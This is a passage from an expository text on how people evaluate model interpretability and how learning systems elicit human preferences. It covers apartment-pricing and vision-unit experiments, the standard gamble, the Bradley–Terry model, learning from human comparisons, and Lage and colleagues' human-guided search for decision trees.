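In this formula, u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000 gives the model's prediction a weight of 0.5. Again, people did not give significantly more weight to the simple, visible model. But this time, seeing the model's formula did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes.

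Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms, and that pricing the apartments first had made them look more carefully. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula did worse on the unusual apartments, as before, but the difference was no longer significant among those who did get it. This fits the explanation well, although most users won't get a message that points to the problem.

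These experiments show that a person can predict a model well and still miss its errors, so a high simulation score is poor evidence that a model will be safe to rely on. They shouldn't be read as a case against transparency, because the researchers found the model's weakness by reading its formula, and designed the strange apartments around it. The researchers had time, knew how linear models work and were looking for faults, while the participants were laypeople pricing one apartment after another.

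### Choosing the image that activates a unit

A person can't simulate a modern image-recognition network by hand, but can try to predict how one small part of it behaves. One such part is a unit, which produces a number, called its activation, that rises when certain patterns appear in an image. Researchers often try to understand a unit by looking at the images that activate it most. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how much people learn this way in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*.

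One side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit strongly, and the other shows nine that activate it least. Between them are two new images, one that activates the unit strongly and one that activates it weakly. The participant chooses the one they think activates the unit more and indicates how confident they are. The reference images are either photographs or synthetic images that a computer generates to produce an extreme activation. The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct choices, and guessing gives 0.5.

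The researchers compared nine vision models, with 84 randomly chosen units from each and at least 63 participants per model. Each participant answered 40 real questions and five easy ones to check attention, and 30 people saw each unit. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, an architecture almost ten years old with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

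People were right about 80 per cent of the time for all the models when they had photographs as references. Neither larger models nor more training data made units easier to understand, and the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The synthetic pictures helped less than photographs for every model the researchers tried them on.

The score of 80 per cent depends heavily on the choice of images. In the main experiment, the two images in the middle came from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with slightly less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Performance dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. In this harder version, people did not reliably do better on the units they had understood best in the easier one.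 Many participants had apparently learned to recognise what activates a unit most strongly, but not how it responds to more typical images.

Other tasks are harder to get right by guessing. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) is an experiment on features inside six vision models. Participants look at images that activate a feature, with heat maps showing where it appears. Some then click where they expect the feature to appear in a new image, and others describe it in their own words. Clicking tests whether people can apply their idea of the feature to a new image, and the descriptions show what people think the feature is.

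All these experiments are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing the roughly seven thousand units of GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses more efficient methods for a related kind of study, in which online workers evaluate descriptions of what individual neurons respond to. These methods cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720, reportedly without a loss of accuracy. At that price, researchers can afford to check a new description method with people before they adopt it. The study compared five of the best-performing methods, and Linear Explanations was the clear winner, though this doesn't show that its descriptions are good enough for a particular use.

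### Size and sparsity as proxies

Size is the most common proxy for interpretability. Lage and colleagues write that nobody would find a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five. But an algorithm usually has to choose between models much closer in size, such as trees with nine and twelve nodes, and the experiments only partly support using size as a proxy in those cases.

The alien experiments suggest that counting lines leaves out the more important sources of difficulty. A new concept slowed people down several times as much as an extra line of rules, so an algorithm that shortened its rules by defining new terms could produce a model that has fewer lines but takes longer to use. Designers have also tried to avoid repeating conditions across rules, but repetition made little difference to people's speed.

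A model is sparse if it uses few features. Sparsity helped people predict the apartment model's output, but only when they could see the formula. It did not make them follow the model's good advice more closely. A unit in a network is also called sparse if it responds to few images. Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a unit's sparsity and their participants' scores, though one might expect sparse units to be easier to understand because they seem to stand for something specific.

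Sometimes people prefer the larger model. For example, the mushroom study cites a report by Lavrač in which doctors liked longer decision trees. One possible reason is that a short tree looks careless because it leaves out factors that a doctor would normally check. Lage and colleagues mention two other papers in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable. They also mention a study of recommendation systems in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate idea of how the system worked.

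Lavrač's report is evidence of which trees doctors preferred. The doctors might have been slower or less accurate with the longer trees and still preferred them. Testing whether longer trees are easier to follow would require giving doctors both shorter and longer trees and measuring their speed and accuracy with each. The search can then use response time as a target, as it did in the mushroom study.

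### Ratings, performance and faithfulness

Asking people whether they understand a model is easier than testing them. In the alien experiments, ratings would have been a fair substitute for tests, because people rated most of the explanations that slowed them down as harder. But the participants were online workers with a fixed amount of work, and Lage and colleagues point out that finishing faster meant a higher hourly wage. Participants may therefore have rated the explanations by their effect on pay rather than by their difficulty.

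In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula said they were more confident in the model than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates followed the model no more closely. The difference in confidence was small and did not appear in the second experiment, so it is weak evidence about confidence. Still, a questionnaire would not have predicted what people did in either experiment.

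Performance on one task can also fail to predict performance on another. Buçinca and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, compared people who predicted an AI's decisions with people who made the decisions themselves with the AI's help. Neither the results of the prediction task nor people's ratings of trust and preference predicted how well people decided with the AI's help. A likely reason is that a prediction task forces people to study the AI, while someone making a decision can just glance at its advice. This is a problem for human-grounded evaluation, because predicting a model's output, known as forward simulation, is one of its standard tasks.

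Even a person who does well on a task may have a false idea of how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness to the model's reasoning. Suppose a model detects pneumonia by recognising a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. A heat map that wrongly highlighted the lungs would convince most doctors, while the correct one, highlighting the label, would look absurd to them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's judgements of an explanation can't establish its faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation.

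Forward simulation is somewhat better than a rating at exposing a false explanation. Doctors who rely on the heat map of the lungs to predict the model will be wrong when a healthy patient's X-ray carries the label, so the test works only if it includes such a patient. *Rules or Weights?* chose cases so that each explanation's prediction agreed with the AI's 90 per cent of the time. A participant who applied the explanation perfectly would therefore mispredict the AI in one case out of ten. People can also predict a model correctly from their own knowledge of the subject and ignore the explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* avoids some of this uncertainty by using a simulated AI. The researchers decide what each classification is based on, so they know which heat maps are correct.

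Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, compared three explanation methods by asking 62 people whether faces looked angry or happy. People saw only the pixels that a method had marked as most important to a model, starting with 5 per cent of the image and rising to 60. They answered most accurately when the pixels were chosen by guided backpropagation. The researchers also computed scores without people, but these gave no clear ranking of the methods.

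But when the model was wrong, people who saw the pixels highlighted by guided backpropagation also tended to give the model's wrong answer more often. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as a harmful tendency to follow the algorithm. The pixels may instead have shown people what misled the model and misled them in the same way, as one would expect of a faithful explanation. In a forward simulation task, the same answers would have counted as correct.

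## How do learning systems find out what people prefer?

Researchers can test only a small number of models with people, so a learning system has to learn as much as it can from each answer. Decision analysts faced this problem before machine learning researchers did. They wanted to advise patients on choices that depend on each patient's values, but patients will answer only a limited number of questions.

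### The standard gamble

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A ranking can't supply these numbers, because it doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. The standard gamble measures how far apart they are by the risk a person would take. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a typical medical version. A person imagines having a condition that limits their activities, and a pill that will either cure it or cause a painless death. The interviewer asks whether they would take the pill, and varies the chance of a cure until the answer changes.

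Suppose full health has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0. If the person would take the pill at a 95 per cent chance of a cure, refuse it at 85 per cent, and can't decide at 90 per cent, the utility of living with the condition is

$$u = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

A mushroom picker could answer the same kind of question about decision trees, choosing between a middling tree for certain and a lottery between the easiest tree and the hardest. If she had no preference when the lottery gave a 60 per cent chance of the easiest tree, the middling tree would score 0.6.

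The calculation assumes that people judge a gamble by its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who dislikes gambling itself will refuse the pill at 90 per cent, and the method will then overstate how content they are with the condition. The calculation also assumes that people can compare any two outcomes and have a fixed point of indifference. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that the result depends on the order in which the interviewer varies the probabilities. They also note that answers are least reliable close to the point of indifference, where the method relies on them most.

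Interviews about preferences can also be too long. Chajewska and colleagues worked on prenatal testing, which can detect Down's syndrome but increases the risk of miscarriage. Their model had 108 outcomes, and a full interview would need a series of gambles for each outcome that could actually happen. Clinicians often avoided such interviews by using one utility function for everyone, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. But the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

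### Asking only what could change the decision

Chajewska and colleagues' program learns only as much of a woman's utility function as it needs to make a good recommendation. It starts by working out the best recommendation from the range of utilities found among other women. It then asks the question with the highest value of information, the one whose answer should improve the recommendation most on average. After each answer it updates its estimates, and it stops when the expected loss from a wrong recommendation is small enough.

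They tested this on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women. The program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and never more than 16. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1, but the worst was 0.28. With a stricter stopping rule, the program needed an average of 5.9 to 9 questions, and the worst loss fell to 0.087. The questions were fairly easy, because most were far from the woman's point of indifference. However, the program took its answers from the stored utilities, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when real people make mistakes.

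In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) gave every answer some probability of being wrong and attached a penalty to every question. He also found that a program that chooses one question at a time can stop too early. Suppose it recommends no test, and would change its recommendation only if it learned both that a woman isn't very worried about miscarriage and that she finds uncertainty hard to bear. Each question on its own then has a value of zero, so the program asks neither. Boutilier instead planned the whole sequence of questions, which takes much more computation.

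These methods assume that the designer already knows which features matter. But people often think in terms of their own features, such as whether a car is "safe", which means different things to a parent and to someone who drives fast. In *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility* (Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, 2010), a program learns such a concept by asking the user whether particular cars are safe, and also asks how much safety matters to her. It then recommends the car with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most she could lose by taking that car instead of the best one for her, given her answers so far. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier) had earlier used the same criterion to choose which standard gamble questions to ask.

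For example, suppose one car is worth 60 points to the user and another, with side airbags, is worth 50. A safe car is worth 30 more. The second car is known to be safe, but the program has not established whether safety requires side airbags, which the first car lacks. If it does, the cars are worth 60 and 80, and recommending the first would lose 20 points. If it doesn't, they are worth 90 and 80, and recommending the second would lose 10. The program therefore recommends the second car, which has the smaller possible loss, or asks the user whether the first is safe. If the first car were worth 90 points without the safety bonus, it would be the better choice either way, and the program wouldn't need to ask.

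This is useful for vague concepts because a person has to make a concept precise only where the choice depends on it. But Boutilier and colleagues assume that the user has an exact definition in mind, made up of features in the catalogue. If a user isn't sure whether a car counts as safe but answers "no", the program will discard definitions that she might have accepted.

### The Bradley–Terry model

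Most people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to evaluate a gamble. The Bradley–Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. Let p_AB be the probability that a person chooses tree A over tree B. The odds of choosing A are p_AB / (1 − p_AB), so a probability of 2/3 gives odds of 2 to 1. The model assumes that odds multiply, so if the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they are 4 to 1 for A over C.

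Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. We can therefore give one tree a score of 0 and let every other tree's score, s, be the logarithm of its odds against that tree. For any two trees, the logarithm of the odds is then the difference between their scores:

$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = s_A - s_B$$

Solving for the probability gives the usual form of the model, in which the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference:

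$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference of 0.69 gives 67 per cent.

Suppose people compare three trees in pairs, 15 times per pair. They choose A over B, B over C and A over C 11 times each, so A has 22 wins, B 15 and C 8. The best scores are those that make these results most probable. Setting the derivative of the log-probability to zero shows that, at these scores, each tree's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

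The scores are easier to find by working with strengths, where a tree's strength is e raised to its score. Every tree starts with a strength of 1. In each round, a tree's new strength is its number of wins divided by the sum, over its two opponents, of 15 divided by the pair's combined strength. For A this gives 22 / (15/2 + 15/2), or 1.47. B stays at 1 and C falls to 0.53, so the ratio is about 2.8 to 1.9 to 1. A second round gives about 3.5 to 2 to 1, and further rounds approach 4 to 2 to 1. At those strengths, A's predicted wins are 15 × 4/6 + 15 × 4/5 = 22, B's are 15 × 2/6 + 15 × 2/3 = 15, and C's are 15 × 1/5 + 15 × 1/3 = 8, which match their actual wins. The scores are the logarithms of these strengths: 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

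The fit isn't perfect, since the model predicts 12 wins for A over C and people chose A only 11 times. The model can also fail to capture any of people's preferences. If they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 11 to 4, every tree would have 15 wins and so the same score, and the model would predict even odds for every pair.

Bradley–Terry scores measure how consistently people choose one tree over another, not how much easier it is to use. If everyone notices that one tree has an extra question, they may all choose the shorter one, and the fitted difference between the scores will grow without limit even though the shorter tree is barely easier to use. An algorithm therefore can't use these scores alone to weigh ease of use against accuracy.

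### Choosing the next comparison

Since people can compare only a small share of the possible pairs, a system should choose its comparisons carefully. In active query selection, it keeps a range of plausible scores for each tree and asks the question that it expects to reduce this uncertainty most. Abbas (2004), in *Entropy methods for adaptive utility elicitation*, applied the idea to utilities. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For two possibilities with probabilities q and 1 − q, it is

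$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

which is 1 bit when the two are equally likely and 0 when one is certain.

Suppose tree A has a known score of 0. Tree B's score is either 2.2 or −2.2, and tree C's is either 0.4 or −0.4, with both values equally likely for each tree. The system can ask a person to compare A with B or A with C. Either way, it has a 50 per cent chance of guessing the answer, and there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the score of the tree being compared with A.

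The Bradley–Terry model gives B a 90 per cent chance of winning if its score is high and 10 per cent if it is low. Whichever tree the person chooses, the system will be 90 per cent sure of B's score, so the answer would reduce its uncertainty from 1 bit to H(0.9) = 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. C would win 60 per cent of the time with the high score and 40 per cent with the low one, so an answer would leave H(0.6) = 0.97 bits of uncertainty, a gain of only 0.03 bits. The system should ask about B, because the comparison with C is close whatever C's score is, and the answer would mostly be noise.

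The best question also depends on what the answers are for. If tree B is too inaccurate for anyone to use, learning its score is pointless, and Chajewska and colleagues' value of information would be zero. With a related aim, *VISTA* (2026) picks survey questions by how much they are expected to reveal about the person's answers to other questions. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the first one was.

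### Goals that people recognise but cannot write down

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. Someone normally has to write a formula for the reward, which is difficult for a goal like doing a good backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the formula with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict people's judgements.

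A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't compare them. The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum is the clip's score in a Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores predict people's choices, assuming people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Meanwhile, the agent learns to earn more of the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips. To choose which clips to show, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This crude form of active query selection did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random.

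On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the real reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agent learned to play most of seven Atari games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours on the comparisons for each task. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour.

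Human comparisons sometimes trained an agent better than comparisons generated from the real reward. This happened with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. But people had to keep judging new behaviour throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. An algorithm searching for interpretable trees could go wrong in the same way if it moved on to kinds of tree that nobody had judged.

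The method is now a standard way to train language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. In 2017, 5,000 judgements of clips cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, but each took only a few seconds, and long answers take longer to judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) describes human judges of long answers as expensive and hard to recruit. Using a language model as the judge is much easier, but its preferences differ substantially from people's. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) recommends checking the model's judgements against people's where possible. The Bradley–Terry assumption is still in use, although *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for preference-based reinforcement learning, warns that it can lead to wrong inferences when people make systematic errors.

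### Elicitation by conversation

A comparison doesn't reveal why someone chose as they did, but a language model can ask them in ordinary words. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their decisions in new cases. In different versions, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge. Other groups among the 388 participants wrote a description of their preferences or labelled existing examples. The topics were which articles participants would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

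The interviews led to better predictions than people's written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also accounted for speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on every topic, though the difference for moral decisions wasn't statistically significant. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

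For email addresses, the written descriptions led to slightly worse predictions than having no information about the person. This may have been chance, but some people had described rules that they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". This person had probably listed only the endings that came to mind. An interviewer that invents test cases can find such an omission by asking about a university address.

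Later methods choose questions more systematically or train models to ask them, but much of the evidence for these methods comes from simulated people. *BED-LLM* (2025) selects questions by their expected information gain. In a test where a language model acted out 200 user profiles, it produced better film recommendations than prompting a model to ask questions. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains a model to ask better clarifying questions, also using conversations generated by a language model. Each simulated film fan has a written paragraph of tastes, whereas a person with a vague notion may not have worked out an answer until someone asks. Li and colleagues found that simulated people were good substitutes for real ones on articles and email addresses but not on moral decisions.

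*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) reports a less encouraging test with real people. A language model interviewed 46 people for an hour each, and another model used the transcripts to predict their decisions on questions involving values. It did no better than always predicting the majority's answer. The results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points, at least for participants like these. The transcripts did help to identify people's personality types. According to an audit by language models, most of the wrong predictions concerned decisions where nothing in the transcript favoured one option over another.

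Li and colleagues' interviews were much shorter but stayed close to the decisions being predicted, which may explain why they worked better. An interviewer who wants to know what a doctor means by "interpretable" should probably show her examples of decision trees. The best way to ask may also depend on the person. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), responses to a system's questions seemed to vary more between users than between tasks.

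### What each kind of answer leaves open

Suppose the doctor is helping to choose a tree. Her comparisons rank the trees, but they don't establish whether any of them is interpretable enough to use, because one will rank first even if she can't follow any of them. A forced choice also hides the cases where she sees no difference or would say that it depends. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 language models both of these options when asking for their preferences, and every model chose one of these two answers at least 48 per cent of the time. People may be more decisive, but they can't express indecision either if the form doesn't allow it. Christiano and colleagues let people express indecision, but left the pairs that people couldn't compare out of the training data. This makes sense for teaching a robot, but those pairs could also show where a notion is vague.

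Ratings can supply the missing threshold, for instance if the doctor would use any tree she rates five or higher. But what she means by five may change from week to week. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In their robotics experiments, a reward model also learned better from comparisons than from scores. However, a computer supplied both kinds of feedback, so this result reflects how hard the scores were to predict, not how well people rate.

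In a demonstration, the doctor draws a tree herself. The tree shows which questions she would ask and in what order, but not which choices matter to her or how different another tree could be before she rejected it. She may also be unable to draw the tree she would most like, just as people can recognise a backflip without being able to steer a robot through one. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method that combines demonstrations with comparisons by assuming that a human demonstration is always better than the agent's attempt. With decision trees, an algorithm that assumed this could not learn that it had found a tree the doctor prefers to her own.

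Free text can give reasons that the other formats miss. The doctor might explain that blood pressure should come first because she always has that reading available. But a description rarely says how much each reason counts or where it stops applying. In an example from Li and colleagues, someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis could mean professional matches or advice on their serve. An interviewer can ask which they mean, but the way it asks may impose a distinction that doesn't fit the person's preference. For example, the instructions for one interviewer in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) suggest asking whether the user wants a "brief", "moderate" or "detailed" answer, which is little help to someone who wants detail only on the difficult parts.

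Combining formats can fill some of these gaps. In the experiments in *From Weights to Words* (2026), people chose between two options at a time, some added comments in their own words, and everyone then judged a summary of the preferences a model had inferred. A doctor could use such a summary to correct a wrong inference, such as that she likes short trees when she actually likes trees that start with blood pressure. But if she has no settled view on whether nine questions are too many, she will probably answer anyway unless the form lets her decline.

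## Can people guide the search for an interpretable model?

Choosing questions carefully matters even more when each one takes a small experiment to answer. In their 2018 mushroom study, Lage and colleagues used people's response times to steer a search through hundreds of accurate models. To score a single decision tree, they had to give several people a quiz about it. They therefore designed an algorithm to choose which trees to test and limited it to ten quizzes per search.

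### Why the prior comes from experiments

Lage and colleagues wanted to find the model M that maximises p(X | M) p(M), where the likelihood p(X | M) is higher for more accurate models and the prior p(M) is higher for more interpretable ones. Researchers already used formulas as priors, often without calling them that. For example, many train linear models with a penalty on the total size of the weights, which tends to remove the less useful features. This is equivalent to giving a higher prior to models with small weights. Such a formula is easy to optimise, but it helps only if the researcher already knows how to calculate interpretability from the model. Lage and colleagues did not want to assume this, so they estimated p(M) from experiments with people.

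For one input x, a tree's score depends on how long people take to predict its label:

$$\text{score}(x, M) = \max\big(0,\; t_{\max} - \bar{t}(x, M)\big)$$

Here t̄(x, M) is the average response time, and t_max is a cap high enough that only outliers exceed it. The prior p(M) is proportional to the tree's average score over all inputs. With a cap of 60 seconds, a tree that takes people 12 seconds for one mushroom and 20 for another scores 48 and 40, or 44 on average. Asking people about all 8,000 mushrooms would be impractical, so each quiz had eight questions. The researchers used the same inputs for every tree so that no tree would score higher just because it had easier cases.

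The likelihood is the same for every model above an accuracy threshold. The threshold was 95 per cent for the mushroom data and 80 per cent for the census data, where the trees predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A mushroom tree with 99 per cent accuracy therefore has no advantage over one with 96 per cent. In the conference reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer suggested dropping the probabilities and looking for the model people can use fastest among those above the threshold, which would give the same result. It would also make clear that whoever sets the threshold, not the algorithm, decides how much accuracy to give up for an easier tree.

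### Choosing the next tree to test

Measuring accuracy takes almost no effort, so the search starts there. Lage and colleagues trained 500 trees on each dataset with random settings, such as a maximum depth between one and seven questions, so that the trees would differ. They removed end points that did not improve accuracy and considered only trees above the accuracy threshold. People then took a quiz on one tree, and the algorithm used the result to predict response times for the trees nobody had tested.

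It made these predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that here assumes similar models have similar response times. Two trees count as similar if they rely on the same features to about the same extent. For each untested tree, the Gaussian process gives a predicted time, μ, and an uncertainty, σ, which is larger for trees unlike any that people have tried.

Suppose the algorithm initially expects every tree to take 20 seconds, give or take 6, and people then average t seconds on the tree in the quiz. Let r be the correlation that the algorithm assumes between that tree's time and another's, from 0 for unrelated trees to 1 for identical ones. Its prediction for the other tree is

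$$\mu = 20 + r\,(t - 20), \qquad \sigma = 6\sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

If people took 12 seconds, the predicted time for a tree with a correlation of 0.8 is 13.6 seconds, with an uncertainty of 3.6. For a tree with a correlation of 0.2, it is 18.4 seconds, with an uncertainty of 5.9.

The next quiz is about the tree with the lowest confidence bound, μ − κσ. The number κ determines how much the algorithm favours uncertain trees, and the researchers found that 1 worked well. In this example the bounds are 10 for the similar tree and 12.5 for the dissimilar one, so the algorithm tests the similar tree. If people had taken 26 seconds on the quiz, the bounds would be 21.2 and 15.3, and the algorithm would test the dissimilar tree.

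The bound can also lead the algorithm to test a tree with a slower predicted time. Suppose one tree is predicted to take 18 seconds, with an uncertainty of 6, and another 15 seconds, with an uncertainty of 1. With κ equal to 1, the algorithm tests the 18-second tree, because 18 − 6 = 12 is below 15 − 1 = 14. That tree could be faster than any tested so far, while the 15-second tree is unlikely to be much faster than predicted. With κ equal to 0, the algorithm would test the tree with the fastest prediction every time, and might never discover a better kind of tree. Unlike active query selection, which chooses the query that reduces uncertainty most, this rule doesn't use quizzes on trees that are almost certainly slow.

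This approach depends on how the algorithm measures similarity between models. Another reviewer for NeurIPS gave the example of a linear model with a few large weights and a copy of it with many tiny weights added. The algorithm would treat the two as nearly identical, although the copy is much harder to read. The same could happen with decision trees, since one tree can have many more splits than another while each feature has about the same importance in both. A quick result on the short tree would then make the long one look promising too. Lage and colleagues list better measures of similarity among their plans for future work.

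### Explaining a neural network with local trees

People can't work through a neural network in the same way. Lage and colleagues trained 250 networks to predict which type of forest covers a piece of land, with an accuracy threshold of 75 per cent. They planned to score each network by how quickly people could use small decision trees that imitate it around particular inputs.

To explain the network's answer for an input x, the algorithm samples 10,000 nearby points and records whether the network gives each the same answer as x. It then trains decision trees to predict this, starting with shallow ones and stopping at the first that is right for at least 90 per cent of a separate set of points. The time people take to use this tree counts as their time for the network at x.

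If more than about 75 per cent of the sampled points fall on one side, the algorithm doesn't build a tree. It treats x as far from the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, and gives it the maximum score, as if people needed no time. This rule can strongly affect the ranking. Suppose the cap is 60 seconds, 40 per cent of one network's inputs are near its boundary, and people average 20 seconds on its local trees. Its score is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52. A second network, with 80 per cent of its inputs near the boundary and local trees that take people 12 seconds, scores 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × 60 = 50.4. The first network ranks higher, even though people take longer on its trees, because fewer of its inputs require one.

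Relying on local trees may be reasonable if people want to know only what would change an answer, but an applicant whose loan was never close to approval may still want to know why. Two NeurIPS reviewers were unconvinced by the local trees, and one pointed out that a model can be easy to explain around each input and still be opaque as a whole. Lage and colleagues tested the search on neural networks only in simulations, not with people.

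### Simulations with a known answer

In the simulations, Lage and colleagues replaced people with a formula, using four proxies for interpretability: the number of nodes, the number of features in the model, the average number of questions needed to reach a label, and the average number of different features in those questions. They treated one proxy as the true measure of interpretability, found the best model by that measure, and checked where it ranked on each of the others. It sometimes ranked very low, so someone who optimised the wrong proxy could miss the best model by a wide margin.

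The researchers also calculated the right proxy on only a few inputs, since people can answer only a few questions. This often identified the best model more reliably than calculating the wrong proxy on 1,000 inputs, though the neural networks needed a larger sample than the trees. But the only source of error in this simulation was the choice of inputs. Real response times also vary with people's mood, skill and attention, so a human quiz with the same number of questions would be less reliable.

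The search also found better models than random selection did, for every proxy on all three datasets the researchers report. They ran the search 100 times with each proxy, allowing ten tests per run, and compared it with 1,000 random selections of ten models. Random selection is a fairly weak baseline, since the best of ten trees picked at random from 500 would rank about 46th on average if there were no ties.

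### Two searches with people

Lage and colleagues then ran the search once on the mushroom data and once on the census data, using people's response times. The times fell during each search and ended about the same as those for two trees that the researchers had added for comparison because they did best on one of the proxies. The researchers never gave the algorithm the proxy scores, yet the mushroom search found a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, and the census search found one with the fewest features. They took this as a sign that different kinds of simplicity matter for different data.

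The appendix reports that only seven people took part in the census search and nine in the mushroom search, and that none of the differences was statistically significant. The participants were all graduate students and postdocs in machine learning who probably already knew how to read a decision tree, so we may learn little from their times about what slows down a doctor or a mushroom picker.

Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because people had had more practice by the time they saw the later trees in a search. As a check, one person took the same quiz ten times and became only about two seconds faster, which was small compared with the differences between trees. This suggests that practice had little effect, but people differ in how quickly they learn. The algorithm's settings also made it treat each average time as almost exact, so a lucky result on one tree could have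 drawn the rest of the search towards similar trees.

With one search per dataset, it's hard to tell whether the mushroom and census results differed because of the data or by chance. A second mushroom search with a different starting tree might have ended at a tree with few features.

The reviewer who had suggested dropping the probabilities also objected that none of the trees found with people's help beat the trees that scored best on simple proxies. The authors replied that the results could be seen as evidence for using those proxies in future. In the review published by NeurIPS, the reviewer answered that it would be easier to test the proxies directly by giving people models that differ on them. This objection is a good one, because a researcher could test the best tree by each of the four proxies with four quizzes, whereas the search needed ten. The search would be more valuable if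 the tree that suited people best did badly on every proxy researchers had thought of, as might happen with doctors who like longer trees, but neither search found such a tree.

Lage and colleagues originally hoped to recruit people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Bringing the same workers back each time the algorithm chose another tree would have been difficult, so different people had to take each quiz. In a pilot study, 33 people answered questions about a tree with medium path lengths and 24 about one with long paths. The average times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, with standard errors of about 3.0 and 2.3, so the difference could easily have been chance. The medians were in the opposite order, at 26.9 seconds for the medium paths and 30.3 for the long ones.

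A full search with samples of this size would have cost around $1,000, and the researchers abandoned the plan. They would have needed roughly 14 times as many people to reduce the standard error of the difference from about 3.8 seconds to 1 second. Having the same people take every quiz solved much of this problem, because a slow reader is slow on every tree. The researchers concluded that such studies should involve the people who will use the model, who are likely to be more patient and know the task better.

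### Is a fast answer a sign of understanding?

The score measures how quickly people answer but not whether they are right. The same reviewer for NeurIPS raised this problem, because a model that people simulate quickly but wrongly should count as uninterpretable. Participants in Lage and colleagues' searches were more than 85 per cent accurate, so they weren't just clicking through. But the questions had only two possible answers, so someone who followed the tree in 70 per cent of cases and guessed in the rest would also be right 85 per cent of the time.

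Earlier experiments offer some support for using speed. The searches closely followed the design of *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which reports that more complex explanations slowed people down but had little effect on accuracy. In the later experiments with aliens, Lage and colleagues told participants to aim for accuracy first and speed second, which they think turned difficulty into longer response times. If people put accuracy first, the time they need is a sensible measure of how hard the model is to follow.

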